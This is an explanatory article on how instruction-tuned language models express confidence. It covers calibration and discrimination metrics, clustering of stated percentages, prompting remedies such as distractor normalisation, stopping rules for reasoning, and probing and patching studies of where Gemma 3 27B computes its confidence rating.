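# Stated confidence, token probabilities and stopping rules in instruction-tuned language models

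## What confidence, calibration and a stopping rule are

A language model's confidence is an estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. The model can state this estimate when asked, as a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure", or software can compute it from the model's token probabilities. Systems built on language models use the estimate to decide whether to show the answer, let the model reason for longer, call another tool, or pass the question to a person. These decisions depend on the estimate helping to tell correct answers from wrong ones. In chat models it often helps little, because they mostly state one of a few high numbers whether the answer is right or wrong.

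Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks but no measurement of whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who can read a model's internal probabilities only where the developer exposes them. For this reason, many experiments use small models with public weights, and their results may not hold for larger or newer models.

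### Where a confidence comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. For a prompt $x$, the probability of a whole output of $T$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_T$, comes from multiplying the probabilities of the single tokens, each given everything before it:

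$$P(w_1 \dots w_T \mid x) = P(w_1 \mid x)\cdot P(w_2 \mid x, w_1)\cdots P(w_T \mid x, w_1 \dots w_{T-1}).$$

Long outputs get tiny probabilities simply because they are long, so researchers often take the $T$-th root before they compare answers.

A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests and suitable replies. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which human ratings or automatic checks reward some outputs over others. They also put the conversation into a chat template, a fixed layout whose markers separate the user's messages from the model's. This further training makes models more accurate, but *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026)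 found that it also made six open-weight models less well calibrated. Many recent models also learn to write a chain of reasoning, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before the final answer.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to use its token probabilities. This is easy on a multiple-choice question, where the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in option B. It is harder on an open question, because the probability is spread over every wording of the same answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which have separate probabilities but express the same answer. To get around this, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Researchers call this probability P(True).

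Confidence can also be read from the text. When asked how sure it is, a model writes "90%" or "highly likely". This stated confidence applies to the claim, however the claim is worded. Reading it requires no access to the network, and it is the only kind of confidence a chat user sees. But the model generates "90%" token by token, like the rest of the reply, so the figure is first of all a probable thing to write at that point in a conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse.

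The meaning of a model's confidence also depends on when one asks for it. Before the reasoning starts, confidence can only be an estimate of the share of attempts at the question that would succeed. Afterwards, it is an estimate of the probability that one particular answer is correct. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two quantities as $P(c=1 \mid x)$ and $P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$, where $x$ is the question, $c$ is 1 for a correct answer, $z$ is the chain of reasoning and $\hat{y}$ is the answer. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, 60% is the correct report beforehand. For a finished attempt, 60% is a poor report because it is too low for the six correct answers and too high for the four wrong ones.

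### Calibration and discrimination

Each of $n$ answers has a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and an outcome $c_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence is calibrated if, for every value $q$, a fraction $q$ of the answers with confidence $q$ are right. For example, 70% of the answers with 70% confidence should be right. Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values.

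The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin $B_m$ between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Researchers can choose the bins freely, and their choice changes the ECE. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers into each of ten bins and, on multiple-choice questions, counted only the model's top choice. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and counted the confidence in all four options. Such differences make ECEs from different papers hard to compare.

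The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2,$$

so that zero is perfect and a constant 50% scores 0.25. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Calibration and discrimination both improve it. That makes it a handy single number, and occasionally a misleading one.

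Discrimination has its own measure, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows, for every possible threshold, what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong ones would pass. With $s_i^+$ for the scores of the $n_+$ right answers and $s_j^-$ for those of the $n_-$ wrong ones,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[s_i^+ > s_j^-] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i^+ = s_j^-]\Bigr),$$

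where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence; AUROC is how often you would win. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The half point for ties matters a good deal for models that repeatedly state the same few confidence values. Some papers, including *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), print the formula without it. Taken literally, that version gives a model that always states the same confidence an AUROC of 0, the same as a model that ranks every pair backwards.

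### A model that always writes "80%"

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and states 80% confidence in every answer. All the answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so the ECE is 0. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 1,600 pairs, all tied in confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. A threshold of 80% or lower accepts every answer, including the 20 wrong ones, and a higher threshold accepts none. The model is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but its stated confidence can't be used to decide which answers to keep or when to stop.

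A second model also gets 80 right, but writes "99%" after each right answer and "95%" after each wrong one. These numbers are far off as probabilities, since none of the answers marked 95% are right, but a threshold of 97% separates all the right answers from the wrong ones.

| Report | ECE (ten bins of equal width) | Brier score | AUROC | Best use of a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "80%" | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 | Accept all answers or none |
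| "99%" if right, "95%" if wrong | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 | Accept the 80 right answers, reject the 20 wrong ones |

The Brier score ranks the first model above the second, even though the second is more useful for filtering answers. The second model's confidence is also easy to correct. With some labelled examples, an engineer can map 99% to 100% and 95% to 0%, which reduces both its ECE and its Brier score to zero. No mapping can make the first model's confidence useful for filtering, because every answer would still have the same confidence.

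A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if it reports the same confidence for every answer. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and had it work step by step. GPT-4 got 93.6% right and reported 100% confidence on every problem, so its ECE was only 0.064, the gap between 100% and 93.6%. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme example, in which a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE.

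Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize calibration or discrimination. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, on the grounds that stated confidence is often badly scaled but may still rank answers usefully. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment, because it ignores whether the stated numbers match actual accuracy. The priority depends on the use. Someone who reads "80%" on a screen needs calibration, as does an engineer who wants to derive a threshold from costs. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a check by a person, and the check always catches the error, answers below 90% should go to the person. This threshold is correct only if answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. For stopping, discrimination comes first, because no threshold is useful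 without it. If discrimination is good, one can find a threshold by trial on labelled examples.

### Stopping rules

A stopping rule says, from what has happened so far, whether to end generation or action now. In its simplest form it watches a score $s_t$, computed after step $t$, and stops at the first step at which the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\tau = \min\{t \ge 1 : s_t \ge \lambda\}.$$

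*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for chains of reasoning. A step may be a token, a sentence, another sampled answer or an agent's tool call. Since the score may never reach $\lambda$, a practical system also sets a maximum number of steps.

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into steps. After each new token, the software checks whether the model has reached a checkpoint. If it has, a verifier computes the score, and a decision function compares it with the threshold. Either the model continues reasoning, or the software inserts a marker that closes the reasoning and the model writes its final answer. Getting a score partway through the reasoning often requires a provisional answer. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes a method in which the software cuts the reasoning off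 after a certain number of tokens, closes it artificially, and has the model answer immediately. The probability of that answer can then serve as $s_t$.

With the model that always writes "80%", such a rule either stops at the first checkpoint or runs to the limit. A score with a decent AUROC might not work much better, because researchers usually compute AUROC over finished answers to different questions. A stopping rule needs the score to change at the right time while the model works on a single question, and a score that separates easy questions from hard ones could still stay the same throughout that work.

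A score's meaning also depends on what it predicts. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the internal states of Qwen3 models to predict whether the current answer would match the final one. A high score means that the answer has settled, though it may be false.

"Stop" can refer to different decisions. Accepting an answer requires knowing how likely it is to be right. Whether to continue depends on what more work would add. At 60% confidence, another thousand tokens may be useful if they tend to turn up errors, but not if the model only repeats its reasoning. Giving up requires a forecast that no later answer will be right either. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second, lower threshold, so that reasoning ends when $s_t \ge \lambda_+$ or $s_t \le \lambda_-$. Stopping at the upper threshold risks accepting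 a wrong answer, and stopping at the lower one risks abandoning a question that the model would have solved.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) considers agents that can trust the next action, abstain or call a human at each step. To choose, the system needs the probability that the whole run will eventually succeed. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that the system should instead estimate whether stepping in now would change the outcome. If a run will fail whatever anyone does, handing it over to a person gains nothing, however accurate the warning.

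The harness, the ordinary software that runs the model's tools and can end its run, can apply the threshold, or the model can apply one itself when it declines to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats forming a confidence and acting on it as two separate stages, so a model can have a good internal signal but use it badly.

### Early history, 2022 to 2023

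In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model now long out of date, to state probabilities for its own arithmetic. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each labelled with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. On new questions with several correct answers, the stated probabilities had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.220, better than the 0.341 for a constant guess and the 0.374 for the probability of the answer's tokens. On multiplication and division, they scored 0.155, no better than the constant guess at 0.153 and worse than the token probabilities at 0.104.

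In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied base models of up to 52 billion parameters. With lettered options in the prompt, the large models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and calibration improved with size and with a few worked examples. But replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, which suggests that the models were better at comparing listed options than at judging any one alone. A version further trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated until the researchers flattened its probabilities with a single adjustment.

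Xiong and colleagues then used a plain prompt to ask chat models for an answer and a confidence on eight datasets. The stated confidences were mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and were too high. Average ECE ranged from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4, and average AUROC from 0.513 to 0.627. GPT-4's highest AUROC was 0.81, on GSM8K. On the same problems, it wrote "100%" every time when the prompt told it to reason step by step.

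## How stated confidence clusters, and what other prompts change

Much newer chat models still usually state their confidence in high, round numbers, as the models tested by Xiong and colleagues did in 2023. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions and then rate their confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). They used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects; the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set; and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions. The software always picked the most probable token, to avoid random variation in the replies.

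| Model | Most frequent report (share of answers) | Accuracy at that report | Share of the three most frequent values | Distinct values used | Entropy (bits) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85% | 85.3% | 21 | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 79% | 78.2% | 28 | 1.88 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 83% | 88.6% | 19 | 1.12 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 76% | 81.5% | 24 | 1.71 | 0.80 |
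| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 79% | 92.1% | 17 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 71% | 90.3% | 15 | 1.01 | 0.74 |

Three values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of each model's reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Entropy measures this spread. If a model writes the value $v$ with frequency $p_v$, the entropy is $-\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$ bits, which is 0 for a model that always writes the same number and 6.66 for one that uses all 101 equally often. The observed entropies of 0.95 to 1.88 bits correspond to an even choice among roughly two to four values.

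The confidence rating each model gave most often was also too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68.4% of its answers at 100, but only 79% of those were right. The gap was smallest for GPT-5.2, which was right on 85% of the answers it rated 95.

The printed AUROCs, 0.74 to 0.88, suggest that these few numbers still rank right answers above wrong ones fairly well, but two of the six AUROCs do not fit the paper's other figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an overall accuracy of 78%, so 1,000 of its answers would include 780 right and 220 wrong. It would rate 684 of them 100, and its 79% accuracy at that rating means 540 of those are right and 144 wrong. The other 240 right and 76 wrong answers would get lower ratings. The 540 right answers rated 100 tie with the 144 wrong ones, and the 240 right answers with lower ratings rank below those 144. Even with a perfect ranking below 100, the AUROC could not exceed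 0.57. The same calculation done separately for each dataset gives an average ceiling of about 0.62, still far below the printed 0.79. Qwen3-30B's printed AUROC of 0.74 is also above its ceiling, which is between 0.64 and 0.69. The other four models pass this check.

The accuracies are also odd, since GPT-5.2 supposedly solved 78% of the GSM8K problems, whereas GPT-4 solved 93.6% in the 2023 study by Xiong and colleagues. The clustering is probably real, because it matches what other researchers have found since, but the AUROCs need replication before anyone relies on them.

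Stated confidence clusters even more in small open-weight models. In the preregistered study *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, 524 trivia questions. The prompt said only that the model was answering trivia questions and should state its confidence as a percentage after the answer. On average, 91.7% of the reports were 95% or above. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never reported confidence below 50% in more than 500 questions. AUROC ranged from 0.527 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B, and all of this separation between right and wrong answers came from the few reports below the top of the scale.

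These results come from one minimal prompt, trivia questions, and models that were already old in 2026. Cacioli acknowledges that a richer prompt might get a usable signal from the same models. He also ran compressed copies, about a third of the usual size, so they would fit on a home computer. Compression probably matters little for the ranking. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) compared compressed and uncompressed versions on the same 3,000 questions, and the AUROCs differed by less than 0.04 in each of four fields of knowledge. That comparison doesn't show whether compression pushes more reports to the top of the scale.

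### Clustering and information

Clustered reports can still be informative. The model in the earlier example gives only two values, "99%" after right answers and "95%" after wrong ones, yet they separate the answers perfectly.

A more typical model might also use two values, but less well. Out of 1,000 answers, it rates 950 at 95, and 760 of these are right. It rates the other 50 at 60, and 20 of these are right. That makes 780 right answers and 220 wrong ones, or 171,600 pairs. In 760 × 30 = 22,800 pairs the right answer has the higher rating. In 760 × 190 + 20 × 30 = 145,000 pairs the ratings tie, and each tie counts half:

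$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{22{,}800 + 72{,}500}{171{,}600} \approx 0.56.$$

One can also measure how much the report reveals about correctness. With $c$ for correctness, $r$ for the report and $H$ for entropy, the information is the uncertainty about $c$ before reading the report minus the average uncertainty left afterwards:

$$I(c; r) = H(c) - H(c \mid r) = 0.760 - (0.95 \times 0.722 + 0.05 \times 0.971) \approx 0.026 \text{ bits}.$$

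Here 0.760 is the entropy of an outcome that is right 78% of the time, and 0.722 and 0.971 are the entropies at 80% and 40%. The report removes about 3% of the uncertainty, while one that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would remove all of it. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) found that the token probabilities of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty on trivia questions.

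If a model states only 95 or 60 as its confidence, an engineer can separate its answers only by setting a threshold above 60 and no higher than 95. This rejects 50 answers, 20 of them right, and the remaining answers are 80% accurate, compared with 78% for the full set. Relabelling 95 as 80 and 60 as 40 would cut the ECE from about 0.15 to zero, but a threshold between the two new values would still reject the same 50 answers.

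Heavy clustering does limit the information, because a report cannot carry more bits than its own entropy. In this example the report's entropy is 0.29 bits, too little to resolve the 0.76 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is right, however well the model chooses which answers get a 60. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports have an entropy of 0.95 bits, which at 78% accuracy would in principle be enough to separate all its right answers from all its wrong ones. They fall short of that because the model writes 100 on so many wrong answers.

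Even where stated confidence ranks predictions decently, thresholds are hard to set when a model uses few distinct values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, an Amazon study, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sort texts into categories. On SST-2, a dataset of 872 film reviews to label as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B used eight confidence values, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its predictions leaves 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Anyone who needs 98% has to move the threshold to the next value and reject 39.7%. Letting the models reason first did not help much. Across four datasets, the five most common values still made up 89% of Qwen3-32B's reports and 90% of Claude's.

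The gaps between values can also distort published comparisons. A common summary of a confidence score is the area under the curve that plots accuracy against the share of predictions rejected. Much published code draws straight lines between the points of this curve, as if one could choose a threshold between two neighbouring values. Merdjanovska and colleagues recomputed the area with steps, which reflect the thresholds that exist. For Qwen3-32B, the area for stated confidence fell from 0.758 to 0.713. Agreement among four sampled answers can take very few values, and its area fell from 0.808 to 0.683, which moved it from the best of five methods to the worst.

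They also tried to fill the gaps. When a model writes "95", it had some probability of writing other digits in both places. Their method replaces the written number with an average over those digits:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units} = d).$$

On SST-2, this increased the number of distinct values from eight to 630, and reaching 98% accuracy required rejecting only 28.1% of predictions. But the average AUROC over the four datasets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. Finer values made it easier to place a threshold but added little information about which answers were right. The method also needs access to token probabilities.

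### Other scales

A new prompt can lower a model's average confidence, which reduces the ECE of an overconfident model, or it can make the model's confidence better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Many papers report only the ECE for their remedies, so readers need care to tell which of the two a remedy achieves.

The simplest change is to the scale. Dai and Wang compared scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, adding Llama-3-8B to their six models, and recommend 0 to 20. Unfortunately they give AUROCs only for the scale from 0 to 100. For the rest they rely on meta-d′, a measure from the psychology of human confidence. It takes a cut-off near the top of the scale and compares the share $H$ of right answers above it with the share $F$ of wrong answers above it:

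$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A score of 0 means that the cut-off does not separate right from wrong at all.

For their headline result, Dai and Wang divide meta-d′ by d′ and call the ratio "metacognitive efficiency". In psychology, d′ measures how well a person tells two alternatives apart, and the confidence rating is a separate judgement. Dai and Wang compute both meta-d′ and d′ from the same confidence reports. Cacioli dropped the ratio from his own paper for this reason, explaining that it then stays near 1 by construction and doesn't measure efficiency.

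Meta-d′ is still meaningful by itself, and on the scale from 0 to 20 it rose for all seven models, from an average of 1.51 to 1.59. ECE fell by 0.02 to 0.04 in the six main models. The reports also spread out. On MMLU, the entropy of GPT-5.2's reports rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, although the new scale has a fifth as many numbers. So a scale from 0 to 20 may improve the ranking slightly, but one can't be sure without AUROCs. Coarser scales did worse, and 0 to 5 was the worst for every model. Merdjanovska and colleagues tried 0 to 9. Both their models' reports clustered more than before, and the accuracy they could get by rejecting predictions barely changed.

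Raising the bottom of the confidence scale did not help in Dai and Wang's tests. When told to use a scale from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, the models still wrote numbers near the top. GPT-5.2's ECE doubled from 0.08 to 0.16, and its meta-d′ fell from 1.84 to 1.38. Part of the fall in meta-d′ may be an artefact. A cut-off 90% of the way up this scale lies at 96, so a model that keeps writing 95 drops below the cut-off even if its ranking is unchanged. A scale from 20 to 100 made no significant difference.

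Given a scale from 3 to 38, the six models still chose multiples of five in 58% to 68% of reports, though only seven of the 36 permitted numbers are multiples of five. Between 8.6% and 21.2% of the reports were well outside the scale. Dai and Wang suspect that the models favour numbers that were common in their training text, which would mean that the reports partly reflect word frequency rather than self-assessment.

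### Words in place of numbers

Asking for confidence in words might avoid the problems with numbers. Cacioli also gave his seven models ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five models that had answered 59% to 76% of the trivia questions correctly now got between 0.2% and 4.2% right, apparently because the prompt told them to classify their confidence and forbade any reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B kept an accuracy of 65.2%, but the software could read only 30.7% of its replies. These results are little evidence about verbal categories in general, but they show that a confidence prompt can damage the answers and that one should check for this.

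Inferring confidence from the words a model already uses in its answers looks more promising. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) tested 80 models and compared stated numbers, token probabilities, and hedges such as "probably" and "might". On average, the hedges did roughly 10% better than the next-best method in both AUROC and ECE, so here the ranking did improve. This method needs an extra step to turn a phrase such as "I am not very sure" into a number before software can apply a threshold. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, describe the usual ways to do this: people assign values to phrases, researchers fit a mapping on labelled examples, or another language model reads the phrase in context and scores it.

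### Asking before the answer

Some prompts try to detach the confidence estimate from the answer, for instance by showing the model its answer as if the user had written it. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the answer altogether. They showed Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o ten questions at a time and asked how many the model could answer correctly, then had it answer the questions in a separate prompt. They call this answer-free confidence estimation.

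The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology, each at high-school, college and expert level. Averaged over these nine groups, ECE was lower than when the models were asked for an answer and a confidence together. It fell from 27.0% to 14.5% for Llama-3-70B, from 33.2% to 13.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 23.2% to 13.2% for GPT-4o. (The paper's results table swaps the averages of the last two models, so the 58.4% reduction its text reports for GPT-4o is actually Claude's.) On 100 hard factual questions from the SimpleQA set, GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 87% to 25%, and its accuracy was about a third.

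Asking about ten questions at once could have caused the improvement. Xu and colleagues ran a version that helps to check this, in which the model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. GPT-4o's average ECE was 17.9% in that version, so grouping accounts for about half of its gain. Claude 3 Sonnet's was 38.7%, worse than with single questions, so its benefit came from leaving the answers out.

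The method can't pick out the bad answers within a group, because all ten questions share one estimate, and Xu and colleagues report no AUROC. The estimates vary somewhat with the difficulty of the group, most clearly with GPT-4o, but the method mostly lowers average stated confidence, and the models became underconfident on easy material. On college biology, where Llama-3-70B gets 90% right, its ECE rose from 1.4% to 17.1%. The method could still help in deciding how far to trust a model on a whole batch of hard questions.

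### Several guesses, and normalising against wrong answers

Other prompts make the model consider alternatives, for example by asking for the two most likely answers with a probability for each and taking the top answer's probability as the confidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that this improved the ranking slightly, raising AUROC from 0.661 to 0.689 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.691 to 0.710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.202 for Qwen and from 0.184 to 0.131 for Claude, but the stated confidences remained just as clustered.

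Asking a model for several guesses can make its stated confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, asked four small models for ten guesses, with probabilities, on each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Compared with asking for a single confidence number, this lowered AUROC sharply for three of the models and raised it for one. Their explanation is that a model with all the candidates in its context can use simple arithmetic to make the probabilities look coherent, even if it has no information about the candidates.

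They therefore ask about each candidate separately. The method relies on suggestibility, their term for a model's tendency to accept whatever claim the prompt contains when it knows little about the subject. For example, GPT-4.1 was asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. The right answer was three, but it answered two, with 100% confidence. When asked separately about nine other numbers of years, it gave 100% confidence to seven of them and 80% to the other two.

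These numbers can't all be probabilities, and their sum shows by how much they overshoot. For an answer $a_0$ with stated confidence $f(a_0)$ and alternatives $a$ that the model has generated itself, the normalised confidence is

$$f_{\text{norm}}(a_0) = \frac{f(a_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(a_0) + \sum_a w_a f(a)\bigr)}.$$

The weight $w_a$ is small if an alternative repeats another one or does not contradict the main answer. A small separate model estimates both repetition and contradiction. Taking the maximum with 1 stops the formula from raising the confidence when the alternatives are implausible. In the example, the sum is 9.56, so the confidence drops from 100% to 10%. The full method, DINCO (distractor-normalised coherence), averages this adjusted confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree with the main one.

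If the sum were the same for every question, dividing by it would only lower the average. But with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the sum tended to be higher on questions that the model got wrong, so the division lowers wrong answers more than right ones. Most of Wang and Stengel-Eskin's results use P(True) as the starting confidence, but they repeated the trivia experiment with stated numbers and got these AUROCs:

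| Model | Stated number | Ten guesses with probabilities | Stated number, normalised | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.791 | 0.604 | 0.870 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.697 | 0.596 | 0.812 | 0.825 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.773 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.857 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.731 | 0.786 | 0.787 | 0.791 |

Normalising improved the ranking for all four models, even without the sampled answers, and reduced the ECE. This is the clearest gain in ranking among the prompting remedies, but it takes about ten model calls per question, and normalising did not always improve the ranking. When Qwen3-8B wrote short biographies and rated the claims in them, normalising alone lowered the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.693, and adding sampled biographies raised it to 0.779.

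DINCO also did poorly with larger models on the harder SimpleQA questions when Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only the models' text. Its ECE was low, at 0.161 for GPT-4.1 and 0.079 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its AUROC was 0.605 and 0.697, compared with 0.750 and 0.748 for simple agreement among sampled answers. The Mufti question suggests one reason. If a model accepts nearly every candidate on nearly every hard question, all its confidences shrink to about 10% and no longer distinguish one answer from another.

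Wang and Zhang's broader comparison covered 24 methods that need only a model's text. No method performed best on all four models and all four dataset settings. Methods that compare candidate answers generally did well, most clearly on multiple-choice questions, where the prompt supplies the candidates.

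## How a model produces the number it states

A model that writes "95" as its confidence after most of its answers may have no better estimate, or it may compute one but not write it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by prompting alone. They can investigate further with open-weight models, because they can read and change what the network computes before it writes the number.

### Activations, probes, steering and patching

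Each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Through a mechanism called attention, a token's activations can include information from earlier tokens but never from later ones. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit on labelled examples to predict something, such as whether an answer is right. Steering adds a vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations $h$ while the model runs, which changes them to $h + \alpha v$. Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another.

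A probe shows only that information is present in the model's activations. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### From the answer to the rating

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used all of these methods on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from their employer, Google DeepMind. They showed the model trivia questions with its own earlier answers and had it rate each answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model might assess an answer only when the prompt asks for a rating, or it might assess the answer as soon as the answer is complete and store the result. The line break straight after the answer helps to distinguish these possibilities, because it comes before the request for a rating and its activations can't depend on that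 request.

For the steering test, the researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were right, so the vector doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering also worked at the final colon, after which the model writes its rating, but the effect there peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. If the model computed its confidence only on request, steering at the line break should have had no effect either.

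The researchers used patching to test how much of the rating the line break can account for. They took 200 answers with high ratings and replaced the input for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about what the answer was. The model's ratings fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at a single token and layer. Restoring them at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none. So the line break holds a usable part of the assessment, which its closeness to the answer alone would not explain. In the reverse test, they overwrote only the line break's activations with an average, and this partly disrupted the ratings.

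Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line break stores how good the answer was or only what it was. They transplanted its activations between questions, matching the questions and answers for length. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence answer. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between answers with similar ratings, which measured the disturbance that any foreign activations cause. The donor's answer was unrelated to the recipient's question, so its content alone can't explain why the rating moved towards the donor's.

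The researchers traced how information from the answer reaches the final colon by blocking attention between tokens. When they blocked the colon's direct attention to the question and answer, about 10% of the ratings changed, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant token. The model therefore doesn't assess the answer afresh at the colon. With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and did so at earlier layers, as one would expect if information flows from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

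With the longer prompt, blocking the link from the line break to the colon made no difference. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that the information travels indirectly, through the hundred or more tokens in between. They found better evidence for the line break's role when they blocked every later token's access to the last token of the answer, which changed 50% of the ratings. When they left only the line break's access open, 20% changed. The line break seems to be an important store of confidence, but not the only one.

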